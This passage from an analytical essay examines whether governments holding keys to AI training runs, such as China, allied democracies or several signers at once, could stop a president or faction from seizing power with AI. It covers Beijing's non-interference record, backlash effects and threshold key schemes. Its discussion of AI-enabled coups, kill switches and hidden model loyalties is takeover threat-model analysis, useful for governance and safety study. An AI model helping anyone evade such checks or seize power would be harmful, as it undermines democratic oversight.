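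Myanmar's army also said it was acting under the constitution, which gives it emergency powers, so that apparent defence of the constitution did not clearly favour either side. China's Foreign Ministry (2019) had used almost the same words about Bolivia after President Evo Morales resigned, so it seems to use them whoever wins. Two days after the Myanmar coup, the ministry denied having supported or acquiesced in it, according to Global Times' *FM denies claims China backs Myanmar upheaval* (2021).

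When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, China's Foreign Ministry (2024) said it would not comment on the country's domestic affairs. It did comment the following week, after Yoon had linked the crisis to Chinese spies. A report posted by Fudan University quotes a spokeswoman who "absolutely opposes" bringing China into the matter. An American president who cited a Chinese threat to justify emergency powers would give Beijing a similar grievance.

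Bader found the same habit in older cases. In 1990 the Chinese ambassador was the first to welcome the Burmese opposition's election victory, but when the generals refused to hand over power, Beijing worked with them. In Cambodia in 1997 it dropped its former allies for Hun Sen, the rival it had hated most, once he was clearly going to win. Bader calls this approach pragmatic, "if not opportunistic".

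The closest thing to an American test is 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on January 7, 2021*, Hua hoped for an early return to normal order, but spent most of her answer on American politicians who had praised the protesters who broke into Hong Kong's legislature in 2019. Fortune (2021) reported that the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, collected comments calling the riot "karma". The Communist Youth League posted photographs of the mob as "the most beautiful sight", according to BloombergQuint's *China Uses Capitol Violence to Cast Narrative of U.S. Hypocrisy*. DW's *Hong Kong and Capitol Hill protests are worlds apart* noted that the Global Times' editor asked people to condemn all illegal violence, though he was complaining about an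 American double standard.

Beijing had good reason to want Trump's administration gone. At the same briefing, Hua accused "anti-China politicians" in it of sabotaging relations and remarked that their days in power were numbered. Even so, she offered no view on who had won the election. One riot that failed within hours is weak evidence, and China could have done little. But Beijing had a motive to speak up for the lawful transfer of power and almost nothing to lose by doing so.

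### Do ties with China keep autocrats in power?

Critics accuse China of propping up dictators, which would count against it as a keyholder. Bader tested the accusation in *China, autocratic patron?* (2015), using data from 1993 to 2008 on state visits, arms sales, aid projects, economic cooperation and trade. Only dependence on exports to China seemed to help autocratic regimes survive, and it did little for democratic ones. She thinks elected leaders benefit less because institutions limit how they can use outside help and how long they can stay in office.

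Her earlier doctoral thesis, which counted all trade and not just exports, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Of the 167 autocratic leaders in the sample, 105 had lost power by 2008, and about 9% fell in an average year.

| Change in the share of a country's trade that is with China | Change in the leader's yearly risk of falling |
|---|---|
| From the lowest share in the data to the average | −2.3 percentage points |
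| From the average to the highest | −7.1 points |
| From the lowest to the highest | −9.5 points |

Sudan had the highest share, at 55%, but the average was about 5%, so most autocrats gained little from trading with China. Diplomacy and economic cooperation had no statistically significant effect in the thesis either.

In a second article, *Propping up dictators?* (2015), Bader found that Chinese economic cooperation was associated with survival in party-based regimes and with collapse in other autocracies. A usurper in Washington who relied on machines and had no ruling party would be more like the autocracies that collapsed, though nobody has a good explanation for why those regimes collapsed.

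These findings are somewhat reassuring, since they suggest that Beijing has not systematically rescued autocrats. They are much weaker evidence about chips. Trade supports a ruler slowly, through the economy, while a code would determine within months whether his data centres worked. And the protection Bader sees in democracies comes from the institutions that a president with an AI workforce would be trying to escape.

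The data are also old. Bader and Hackenesch (2019), in *China*, argue that Chinese policy changed fundamentally under Xi, who announced in 2017 that China was willing to share the experience of its political model, but they found the evidence of China's effect on other regimes very mixed and called for new research. An article in Just Security, by contrast, describes Chinese "concierge services" for autocrats "and those aspiring to be". If that is closer to the truth today, an American plotter could expect some help from Beijing rather than indifference.

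### Would refusing a signature be interference?

Withholding a code until a US president obeyed the Supreme Court would count as interference by the standard that Beijing applies to others, at least if Beijing gave the real reason. On 6 January 2021 Hong Kong police arrested more than 50 politicians and activists. When Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, demanded their release and threatened sanctions, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying called his statement interference in China's domestic affairs and judicial sovereignty. China also objects on principle to international sanctions and to aid that depends on good governance, and withholding the code would impose a similar condition.

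Approving the run would not count as interference under the doctrine, because the president speaks for the United States and has asked for the code. Bader considers this the central problem with non-interference. A government that deals only with whoever is in office strengthens the incumbent against his opponents, even though it claims to leave domestic politics alone.

One of her examples closely resembles a chip licence. Just after Zimbabwe's disputed 2008 election, a ship full of Chinese weapons set out for the country while Mugabe was crushing the opposition. Beijing could present the shipment as ordinary trade with a sovereign government. Dockworkers in South Africa refused to unload the ship, but nobody would have to handle a digital licence in transit.

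Applied literally, the doctrine would lead Beijing to approve a self-coup, because the plotter is the incumbent, and to side with the president against a company executive trying to seize power. If a military faction were fighting the government, Beijing's record suggests it would keep in touch with both sides and congratulate the winner.

But the Chinese government bends the doctrine when its own interests are at stake. In 2002 it closed the border with Mongolia when the Dalai Lama visited, which Bader describes as collective punishment meant to make Mongolians feel their economic dependence. It also pressed Myanmar's junta to talk to the opposition. Chinese officials were furious in 2009 when the junta attacked an ethnic militia without warning Beijing and some 37,000 refugees crossed into China. Bader thinks China shielded Myanmar and North Korea from outside pressure mostly because it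 feared American encirclement.

Beijing could therefore refuse an American training run on grounds of Chinese security without mentioning the US constitution. Its doctrine of non-interference would affect its statements more than its actions. Even so, the doctrine makes it very hard for China to announce in advance, as Western donors did after 1991, how it would punish a self-coup. An American president would have to guess at Beijing's intentions, and Beijing's public statements would embolden him.

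### What would a power grab in China be?

Suppose now that Washington holds the key and a faction in China needs it. China has rules about who holds power, and a plotter could break them. Since 2018, the state constitution has named the Communist Party's leadership as the defining feature of the system. Under the party's charter, its Central Committee of a few hundred people elects the general secretary, and the army obeys the party through the Central Military Commission. But these bodies meet in private, and no independent court could rule that someone had ignored them.

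| Seizure of power | What it would break | What Washington might see | Whom Washington might prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader takes all power from the party's other leaders | Their ability to choose and remove him | Dismissals, missed meetings or nothing | Whoever is easier to deal with |
| Officers overthrow the leader | The party's control of the army | Troop movements, a leader who disappears | The officers, if they promised reform |
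| An AI company defies the party | The party's control of business | A clash with regulators, arrests | Possibly the company |

A corporate seizure of power in China looks least likely, because the Communist Party has strong means of disciplining executives. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks the regulators had halted the record share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. An executive with very capable AI might be harder to discipline. Even then, an American president would be unlikely to refuse the executive's training run, because he would have to justify protecting the Communist Party to Congress.

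Washington might also like the result of a coup. Less than a month after Mao Zedong died in September 1976, his successor, Hua Guofeng, and a few allies used the leadership's own guards to arrest four of the most powerful radicals in the party. The Politburo, the party's inner leadership, approved the arrests only afterwards, which was at best irregular under the party's rules. The arrests ended the Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges and mob violence that Mao had begun, and cleared the way for Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy and established full diplomatic relations with the United States in 1979. If the United States had been a keyholder in October 1976 and had defended the party's procedures, it would have been defending the radicals.

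### Washington's record

Since then, the Chinese Communist Party has had several contested leadership changes, and the US government has mostly treated them as China's own business.

In May 1989 the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using martial law against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Deng, who had left the Politburo but still chaired the military commission, overruled him. Zhao lost his post and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. In his secretly recorded memoir, he said the Politburo's Standing Committee had never properly voted for martial law. So it was at least arguable that a few elders had pushed aside the party's lawful leader by calling in the army.

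Soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more, on the night of 3 June. President George H. W. Bush stopped arms sales to China and on 20 June suspended high-level contacts. Less than two weeks later his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, flew secretly to Beijing in an unmarked military plane. He told Deng that Bush wanted to preserve the relationship. Deng answered that China would never let outsiders interfere in its internal affairs, and that whoever had tied the knot, meaning the Americans, should untie it. The public learned of the trip only in December.

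Bush had strategic reasons for the visit, since China was a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union. In public he complained about the killing of protesters and hardly mentioned who ran the party.

In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit for the state president. The change was lawful and mattered mainly as a signal, because Xi's more powerful posts, as head of the party and of the military commission, had never had a formal limit. The White House said the decision was up to China and that Trump supported term limits in the United States. A few days later Trump told donors in Florida that Xi was now president for life and that Americans might have to "give that a shot some day", according to a recording obtained by CNN. He was apparently joking, but he was not defending collective leadership in Beijing.

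Xi then removed much of the army's high command. He dismissed his defence minister in 2023, and in October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the military commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff. By then, five of the six officers who had joined Xi on the commission in 2022 had been removed or were under investigation.

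The army's newspaper accused Zhang of undermining the system that gives Xi the final say over the armed forces. An American analyst could interpret this as Xi defending party control against disloyal generals, or as Xi removing the last officers with enough standing to refuse him. The visible US response was to look for informants. In May 2025 the CIA had published Chinese-language videos for officials who feared that the purges would reach them, and in February 2026 it released another for military officers. Trump still travelled to Beijing in May 2026.

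### A clear breach and an unclear one

A foreign keyholder would find it much easier to identify a breach of the lawful order in the United States than in China. A president's term ends at noon on 20 January, and courts publish their rulings. Suppose the odds that a plot exists start at 1 to 199, the invented figure used earlier, and a president is 1,000 times as likely to stay in office after the term ends if there is a plot as if there is not. A president who stayed would then raise the chance of a plot to 83%.

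Suppose that the removal of a top general is 1.2 times as likely if Xi is seizing power from the party as it is in ordinary Chinese politics. Five removals would multiply the odds by about 2.5, and the chance of a takeover would still be only 1.2%. Even that estimate is too high if the five removals are part of one campaign, because they would not be independent evidence.

The advantage in the American case is limited because the clearest signs of a power grab come late, and a careful plotter would avoid them as long as possible. Beijing would also have to treat an American court's ruling as decisive, which a government without independent courts at home might be slow to do.

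Beijing could tell fairly well whether someone had violated the US Constitution, but it has no commitment to defending that document. American politicians talk about defending lawful government abroad, but few of them regard the Communist Party's rule as legitimate. If a Chinese faction promised elections, some in Washington would want to give that faction the code.

The Chinese Communist Party would see a treaty clause that let the United States withhold computing power from an illegitimate Chinese government as an attempt at regime change. At the briefing where Beijing's spokesman spoke mildly about Myanmar, another journalist asked him about an anonymous American strategy paper on China. He called regime change a "chimera" and promised to fight back strongly against any attempt to change China's political system. The party would probably accept an American key only if the agreement restricted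 its use to enforcing limits on AI, and it would then have to accept the same restriction on its own key.

### What each side thinks the other wants

Recent writing from both countries shows how little they trust each other. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI is among the greatest threats to a good outcome. Like Forethought, it worries that AI may free rulers from their dependence on human enforcers. Anthropic wants the US and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

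A government that followed this advice would not want to give Beijing a key, and would have less need for one of its own. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chipmaker Nvidia. Export controls therefore already let Washington withhold much of what Chinese developers need, without a treaty and without giving China a key in return. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from such controls, but its view is common in Washington.

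Dodge and Hochberg reject even a limited treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that Beijing "intends to cheat" and favours AI arms control because it is behind. They say courts would make American companies obey the rules, while party officials would let Chinese companies ignore them. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of arms agreements. They also claim that verification is nearly impossible, in a section that they disclose an AI model largely wrote. That claim is weaker than it sounds, since it relies on how hard it is to tell harmful uses from harmless ones, and they barely discuss counting chips in large data centres. The charge about motives is harder to answer. Someone who believes it would see a Chinese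 refusal during an American crisis as another attempt to gain an advantage.

Chinese researchers attribute part of the problem to the United States. Tsinghua University's security centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, since October 2019. Much of the published output has been about agreeing on definitions. In essays that Tsinghua's researchers published separately in June 2026, Sun still finds "persistent deficits in strategic trust" in arms control, and Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China exclusively as a rival. Xiao also worries that as AI systems become harder to understand, governments may mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao and colleagues suggest better communication about AI incidents as one remedy. A hotline could clear up confusion about a malfunction, but it would help less with a refused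 training run, because the refusal would be deliberate and Washington would have only Beijing's word for the reason.

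## What a foreign refusal would do inside the blocked country

If Beijing refused an American president's training run, he would probably be the first person outside the government's AI offices to hear of it, and he could describe it to the public as a technical dispute or as a foreign attack. A president who already meant to exceed his powers would have good reason to call it an attack.

### The refusal as a pretext

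The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets an American president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He can then freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A Chinese decision that stopped work in American data centres would fit that description well. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. When President Yoon defended his martial law in South Korea, he cited Chinese spies, a less concrete threat than a refused licence would be.

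The refusal could also help the president get the weapons and computing power the plot needs. In Forethought's account, a war scare leads armies to adopt robots before anyone has settled whose orders the robots should obey. After a Chinese refusal, the president could demand autonomous weapons at once, take over an AI company's data centres in the name of national security, and spend heavily on chips that need no foreign code. His opponents would have to resist these measures just after a foreign power had shown that it could interrupt American computing.

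The earlier calculation left this out. It assumed that if a veto failed, the plot would go on with the same chance of success as before. If the backlash raises that chance from p to p′, the rival's expected loss from refusing grows by

(1 − e)(p′ − p)(T − G)

where e is the chance that the veto stops the plot, T the value to the rival of a failed attempt and G the value of a new dictator. Take a plot with a 60% chance of success and leave the other starting values alone. Without any backlash, the rival refuses, because refusing is worth −20.8 and consenting −23. If a failed veto would raise the plotter's chance to 75%, the extra loss is 0.4 × 0.15 × 70 = 4.2. Refusing is then worth −25, and the rival consents. A president who can convince Beijing that a refusal would make him stronger might therefore get his code.

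### Would the country rally to him?

Gallup found that approval of George W. Bush rose from 51% to 86% after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the largest such jump on record. But *Rally 'round the Flag*, a book on surges in presidential approval, notes that relatively few wars and security crises have produced one. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2024) examined 46 military disputes using 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries, and found that leaders on average lost support. Seo and Horiuchi think the public was penalising leaders for choosing to enter the dispute. A president whose training run Beijing had blocked could at least claim that he had not started the dispute.

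A foreign threat is even less likely to bring the two American parties together. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick 2021), which included an experiment about China, found that outside threats did little to explain how divided the parties were. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney 2025) reports survey experiments on the Chinese threat, in which a vivid description of the danger reduced polarisation only when respondents also learned that policymakers agreed about the threat. That agreement also made people more willing to break the norms that limit the use of force against China.

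Opposition leaders could therefore strongly influence whether the country rallied behind the president. Joining him in condemning Beijing would strengthen a man who might be planning to get rid of them, but if they refused, he could accuse them of taking China's side.

A president may not need national unity to stay in office, since 34 loyal senators are enough to block the 67 votes required to remove him. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks 2020) reports experiments on how Americans react to news that a foreign power has tried to influence their elections. Even when the interference was modest, people were more likely to condemn it, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation if the foreign power sided with the other party than if it helped their own. If people reacted to a refused training run in the same way, the president's supporters would see an attack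 on their leader, and many of his opponents would be less troubled.

Tomz and Weeks also found that Americans opposed military retaliation for interference in elections, even when their own party was the target. That opposition would make it harder for a president to turn a refusal into a war, though he could still use emergency powers at home. But their respondents were judging election meddling, which does most people no harm they would notice. Withholding every licence could close data centres, destroy jobs and interrupt services that people use every day, and the public might see that as much closer to an attack.

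### Why people would doubt the warning

Some citizens might take the refusal as a warning about their president. How much weight they should give it depends on how often Beijing refuses lawful runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing refuses 60% of the runs that serve a plot, and also 30% of lawful ones because it wants to slow the United States down. A refusal is then only twice as likely if there is a plot, so it should double a citizen's odds that there is one. If Beijing still refused 60% of the runs that serve a plot but only 1% of lawful ones, a refusal would multiply those odds by 60.

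| Citizen | Thought a plot this likely beforehand | After refusal by a keyholder that blocks 30% of lawful runs | After refusal by a keyholder that blocks 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the president | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Undecided | 5% | 10% | 76% |
| Opponent | 30% | 46% | 96% |

In the 30% column, the refusal hardly affects the president's supporters and leaves the undecided still fairly sure there is no plot. It has the most effect on people who already suspected him. The refusal would therefore widen the gap between the two camps even if every citizen reasoned perfectly and nobody cared about party.

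Citizens also have reason to think that Beijing wants them divided. Tomz and Weeks conclude that a state can weaken an adversary by interfering in its elections without provoking the demand for revenge that a military attack would. Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, point out that the common belief that American division emboldens rivals rests on untested assumptions. But a voter who holds that belief will discount a Chinese warning whether or not the belief is true.

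Beijing would be more convincing if it plainly gave something up by refusing. If the president had just lifted tariffs on Chinese goods, few people could explain the refusal as revenge. Beijing might even publish an offer he had made in secret, such as dropping support for Taiwan in return for the code. He would call the document a forgery, and many people would find that plausible, since great powers do forge documents to damage foreign politicians. Independent evidence would help more, for example from an American official who was present when he made the offer.

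### The danger to his opponents

Political parties have long known that foreign help can ruin them. *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin 2016) describes how the United States secretly aided one side in Thailand's 1969 election because that side insisted on secrecy, claiming that "A leak would destroy them". In West Germany in 1953, by contrast, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pressed Washington for open support, which some American officials feared would backfire. Both parties knew their own voters, and Washington took their advice. A keyholder that refused a training run without consulting the president's opponents would lack that advice, and if it did consult them, the president could accuse them of conspiring with a foreign power.

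A 2023 survey suggests how much that accusation would hurt. For *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help to Win an Election?*, Tomz and Weeks had a nationally representative sample of American adults read about a presidential candidate who asked a foreign government for endorsements, advertisements or an investigation of an opponent. Even when the candidate had definitely asked, 73% of Democratic voters and 76% of Republican voters still preferred their own party's candidate. The candidate lost support among swing voters and a minority of the party's own voters, enough to decide a close election. Candidates lost more support for asking China or Russia than for asking Canada or Britain, and more for promising something in return than for simply asking.

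These results would also worry a plotter. If the public learned that a president had traded a concession for Beijing's code, they would know he had asked a hostile power for help and promised it something in return, the combination that voters punished most. Party leaders could soften the damage by defending him or by raising doubts about what had happened. Tomz and Weeks did not test whether voters would forgive a candidate who sought foreign help to stop an antidemocratic opponent, but they suggest the question for future research.

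Opposition leaders might also have to answer for their past statements. In June 2019 Donald Trump told ABC News that he might accept information about political opponents from a foreign government such as Russia or China. "It's not interference. They have information. I think I'd take it," he said, as Tomz and Weeks (2019) recount in *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*. Democrats in Congress reacted swiftly. If a Democrat later used Chinese evidence against a Republican president, opponents would often bring up this episode.

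The danger would be worse in China. If Washington refused a training run that a Chinese leader wanted, officials who urged him to compromise could face investigation as American agents. They would have no free press or independent court to appeal to, and praise from an American president would count as further evidence against them.

### Using the veto to choose the winner

A rival that can refuse training runs because it suspects a plot could also refuse them under a lawful government it disliked and approve them under a friendly one. Voters would soon learn which party the rival would allow to keep the data centres running.

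Great powers have often tried to influence who governs other countries. Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help or harm one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000, about one for every nine competitive elections for national leadership. He later counted more than 180 since the Second World War, according to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*.

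To estimate the effect, Levin compared the governing party's share of the vote in 698 elections in 121 countries, allowing for economic growth, the party's previous result and other influences. Foreign intervention added about 3 percentage points to the vote of the side it favoured, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 points. He calculates that a shift of this size from winner to loser would have reversed the results of seven of the fourteen American presidential elections from 1960 onwards, if the swing states had moved in the same way.

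Open interventions worked better than secret ones. Levin explains that a great power can promise voters more money than any local politician can, or threaten to take more away. A secret campaign has to stay small to avoid discovery. A power that controlled a country's AI chips would have something unusually large to promise or withhold.

However, the average may not apply to a Chinese veto over American chips. Great powers mostly intervened in close races where a major party wanted their help, and they chose methods to suit local opinion, so Levin's data contain few clumsy interventions. His estimate for the Soviet Union and Russia is 3.3 points, with an interval of about −2 to 9, so their help may have had no effect or even hurt the side they backed. The estimate for American interventions is much more precise, but American voters have no comparable experience of a rival that could switch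 off part of their economy.

Outside pressure can succeed despite hostility. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. A few days before the 2000 presidential election, the United States promised to lift its sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost power. His main opponent, Vojislav Koštunica, won outright in the first round with 51.7%. Levin (2017), in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, estimates that without American intervention each man would have won between 43% and 47%, short of a majority. Milošević might then have stolen the election, as he had before. Koštunica had criticised the NATO bombing, which made it hard to portray him as an American puppet.

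In Yugoslavia, a foreign power used its leverage to help voters remove an authoritarian leader, but the same method can be used to help any candidate. In 2025 Trump openly made American financial help for Argentina depend on President Javier Milei's party doing well in that October's elections, and the party won. In a Ralph Bunche Institute interview with Levin, the host used Levin's term for this tactic, "vote with us, or else".

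Without making a threat, a keyholder could take three months to approve training runs under one president and a week under the next, and blame paperwork. In one version of Levin's model, each extra percentage point of growth in income per person adds about 0.4 points to the governing party's vote. If slow approvals cut American growth by two points, the president's party would lose about 0.8 points of the vote. In 2016 Trump won the three deciding states, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than that. Companies that depended on the chips would notice the difference in approval times long before voters did, and could donate to the candidate Beijing preferred.

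### Consent is also a political act

A keyholder could not stay out of the other country's politics by approving every request. Suppose, for example, that Congress has banned the use of federal money to train a model for monitoring citizens, and the president orders the training run anyway. A federal court tells him to stop, but he ignores it and sends Beijing the usual request for approval.

If Beijing approves, the training run begins, and the president will have his model before the courts can enforce their ruling. He can also say that even China saw nothing wrong with it. If Beijing refuses, a foreign government has enforced an American court's order against an American president. Asking for more time would amount to a temporary refusal, which might be enough to stop him if an election was near.

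Under Beijing's doctrine of non-interference, approval would be the neutral choice. But the president's opponents would see that Beijing knew about the court order and supplied the computing power, and they might hold that against Beijing if they returned to office.

### What would soften the backlash

An experiment in Lebanon suggests that people react differently to a foreign power when it defends the rules than when it supports a candidate. Washington had threatened to cut aid if the side it opposed won the 2009 parliamentary election. Two months after the vote, Corstange and Marinov (2012), in *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections*, tested how Lebanese voters responded to foreign messages backing either one side or the democratic process. After the partisan message, voters on the favoured side wanted closer ties with the foreign power, while those on the other side wanted more distant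 ones. The message about the process moderated voters' views of those ties.

The experiment measured attitudes towards the foreign power, not votes, and Lebanese parties had long relied on foreign patrons. In *Replication data for*, a related study of the same election that draws on a survey of 2,500 voters, Marinov argues that educated and politically sophisticated voters will reject partisan help because it harms democracy. If that holds in the United States, the judges, officers and civil servants whose refusal can still stop a self-coup may be among those most offended by a foreign government that appeared to favour one party.

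A refusal would therefore probably cause less anger if it followed a published rule that both countries had agreed to in advance. Having several states refuse together would also help, especially if some were American allies, because voters in the 2023 survey tolerated dealings with Canada and Britain more than dealings with China.

If an American court had already ruled against the president, Beijing would be following an American judgement, and opposition leaders could defend the court without defending China. A refusal limited to one training run would also be harder for the president to exploit than a shutdown, because he could not point to closed hospitals or lost jobs.

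Undecided citizens would probably give more weight to Beijing's earlier conduct than to its explanation for the refusal. They would have some reason to believe the explanation if Beijing had approved large training runs for presidents it disliked and refused at least one that a president it liked had wanted. In the first crisis, Beijing would have no such record on power grabs, and the president could tell Americans that China had simply chosen a side.

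## Arrangements that rely less on the rival's motives

One alternative to a rival's veto is to give the keys to a group of allied democracies. Their governments are more likely than Beijing to care whether a US president holds office lawfully, and he would find it harder to accuse Canada or the Netherlands of trying to weaken the United States.

### A coalition of democracies

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed plan of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants several countries to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of at least human ability. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. He calls the plan tentative, and says in a footnote to a forum version, *My favourite version of an international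 AGI project*, that he has since become more hesitant about it.

The project's founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because they are essential to making advanced chips. Members would do frontier training only through the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do it.

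Voting power would depend on investment. The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale, though companies that bought shares would get no votes. The US could therefore make most decisions alone, but major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

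MacAskill also proposes placing half of the project's data centres outside the US and giving the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for all of them. The project would encrypt each finished model and give every founder part of the key, so nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Shamir's Secret Sharing is a standard way to split a cryptographic key. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number. Whoever splits the number draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each person one point on the line. Any two of them can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

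In a self-coup, the physical controls would matter much more than the votes. Enforcing the treaty is itself a major decision, so a president who controlled the US's 52% of the votes could block any attempt to enforce it against him. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix is even weaker, because it requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but does not also require the founders' separate agreement. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count, the US would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could deploy a model even if every other member objected.

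A training veto has a serious weakness: it can't take away a model that already exists. The split key fixes this, because any four founders could keep a finished model locked by refusing to help decrypt it. But the model has to be decrypted on the chips that run it, and half of those chips would be in the United States. A president who seized those data centres might get a working copy before an ally could use the kill switch.

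MacAskill thinks the US might well reject the kill switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version to him, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Under that version, an American plotter would keep all the American chips.

### Would democracies tolerate a dictator?

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian. Each member fears that the others will disempower it, so members will insist on checks. And few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is safer than one picked at random.

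MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, turn the second reason into a simple model. If each leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them would want to is

0.2ⁿ

With four leaders this is 0.16%. They also cite a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, but only 31% did in the countries most likely to join the project.

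The model understates the coalition's risk. Washington could make ordinary decisions alone, so for those decisions *n* is one and the risk is still 20%. The formula also gives the chance that four leaders all want autocracy, but a plotter needs only their acquiescence. Bill Clinton, for example, congratulated Yeltsin on shelling the Russian parliament, though he did not plan to become a dictator himself.

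It also treats the leaders as independent. A reader of the forum version objected that voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so the politics of several democracies could go wrong at the same time. An American president could also put the same pressure on all of his allies, most of whom rely on the US for their defence.

MacAskill leaves China off the list of founders because he presumes that the US would not accept it. He and Hadshar are also reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. China could still buy shares and votes as an ordinary member, but it would get no kill switch and no part of the key. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders partly to make it easier for China to join. The plan therefore does nothing about a power grab in China, and he concedes that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict.

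Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups advises against centralising AI development unless other risks require it, because no one outside a single project would know enough to find a secret loyalty in its models. MacAskill's draft treaty would forbid models that are loyal to one person or country, but someone would still have to detect the loyalty.

Intelsat is a real but limited precedent for sharing control of a strategic technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with about 60% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from its partners. The US accepted this even though it could have built the technology alone. But the partners voted on matters such as budgets and launches, and an American company managed the satellites.

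### A rival as one key among several

Designers could also give keys to allies and a rival together. Sastry and colleagues compare this kind of control to the locks on nuclear weapons that need several authorised people to open them. Suppose that five governments hold keys to American training runs and decide independently. Each refuses 40% of the runs that serve a plot and 5% of harmless runs (invented numbers). If any one refusal stops a run, the chance of blocking a plot is

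1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ ≈ 92%

If each signer has a 5% chance of refusing a harmless run, the same formula gives a 23% chance that at least one refuses and blocks it. The designers can instead have the chips accept any four or any three signatures, so that blocking a run takes two or three refusals.

| Refusals needed to stop a run | Plots blocked | Harmless runs blocked | Chance that a blocked run served a plot, if 1 run in 200 does |
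|---|---|---|---|
| One, from a single keyholder | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| Any one of five | 92% | 23% | 2% |
| Any two of five | 66% | 2% | 13% |
| Any three of five | 32% | 0.1% | 58% |

Requiring two refusals out of five works better on every measure than having a single government as keyholder. Requiring three almost eliminates mistakes but lets through more plots than a single government would.

These gains depend on the governments deciding independently. Suppose each still refuses 40% of plots overall, but all five tolerate the same half of plots and each refuses the other half 80% of the time. If any one refusal is enough to block a plot, the five now block 50% of plots instead of 92%, and adding more governments that tolerate the same plots would help little.

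The best argument for including a rival is that it will sometimes object when every ally has decided to ignore a plot. If one of the five allies is replaced by a government that refuses 40% of all plots, regardless of what the allies think, the share blocked rises from 50% to 70%. But a rival also has more reasons to refuse harmless runs. If it refuses 30% of them and each ally refuses 5%, a harmless run that any one of the five can stop has a 43% chance of being blocked.

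Requiring two refusals would cut that figure to about 7%, but it would also cut the share of plots blocked from 70% to 49%, because the rival could no longer stop a plot that the allies tolerated. Most of the benefit of including the rival therefore depends on trusting it to refuse alone.

Requiring several refusals also makes the keyholders cheaper to bribe. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows that an outsider can manipulate a committee at no cost if he can offer a different reward for a decisive vote. Suppose three refusals are needed to block a plot, and each of the five governments would lose 50 if it succeeded. The plotter promises each government 51 if its consent is decisive and 1 if it isn't. Each government then does better by consenting, whatever the others do, so all five consent, no single consent is decisive, and the plotter pays only 5 in total.

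A government that expects the others to consent can't stop the run by itself, so it does better to take the payment of 1. If exactly two others refuse, its consent is decisive, and the payment of 51 more than covers its loss of 50. If at least three others refuse, the run is blocked anyway, and consenting still earns it 1. Each government therefore does better by consenting, whatever the others do. When all five consent, no single consent is decisive, so the plotter pays 5 in total while the governments lose 250. If any one refusal could stop the run, every consent would be decisive and the plotter would have to pay 255.

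Real governments are less easily trapped, because they can talk to each other and may be ashamed of a bad vote even if it didn't change the outcome. Publishing every signature would increase the shame but would also show the plotter whom to pay.

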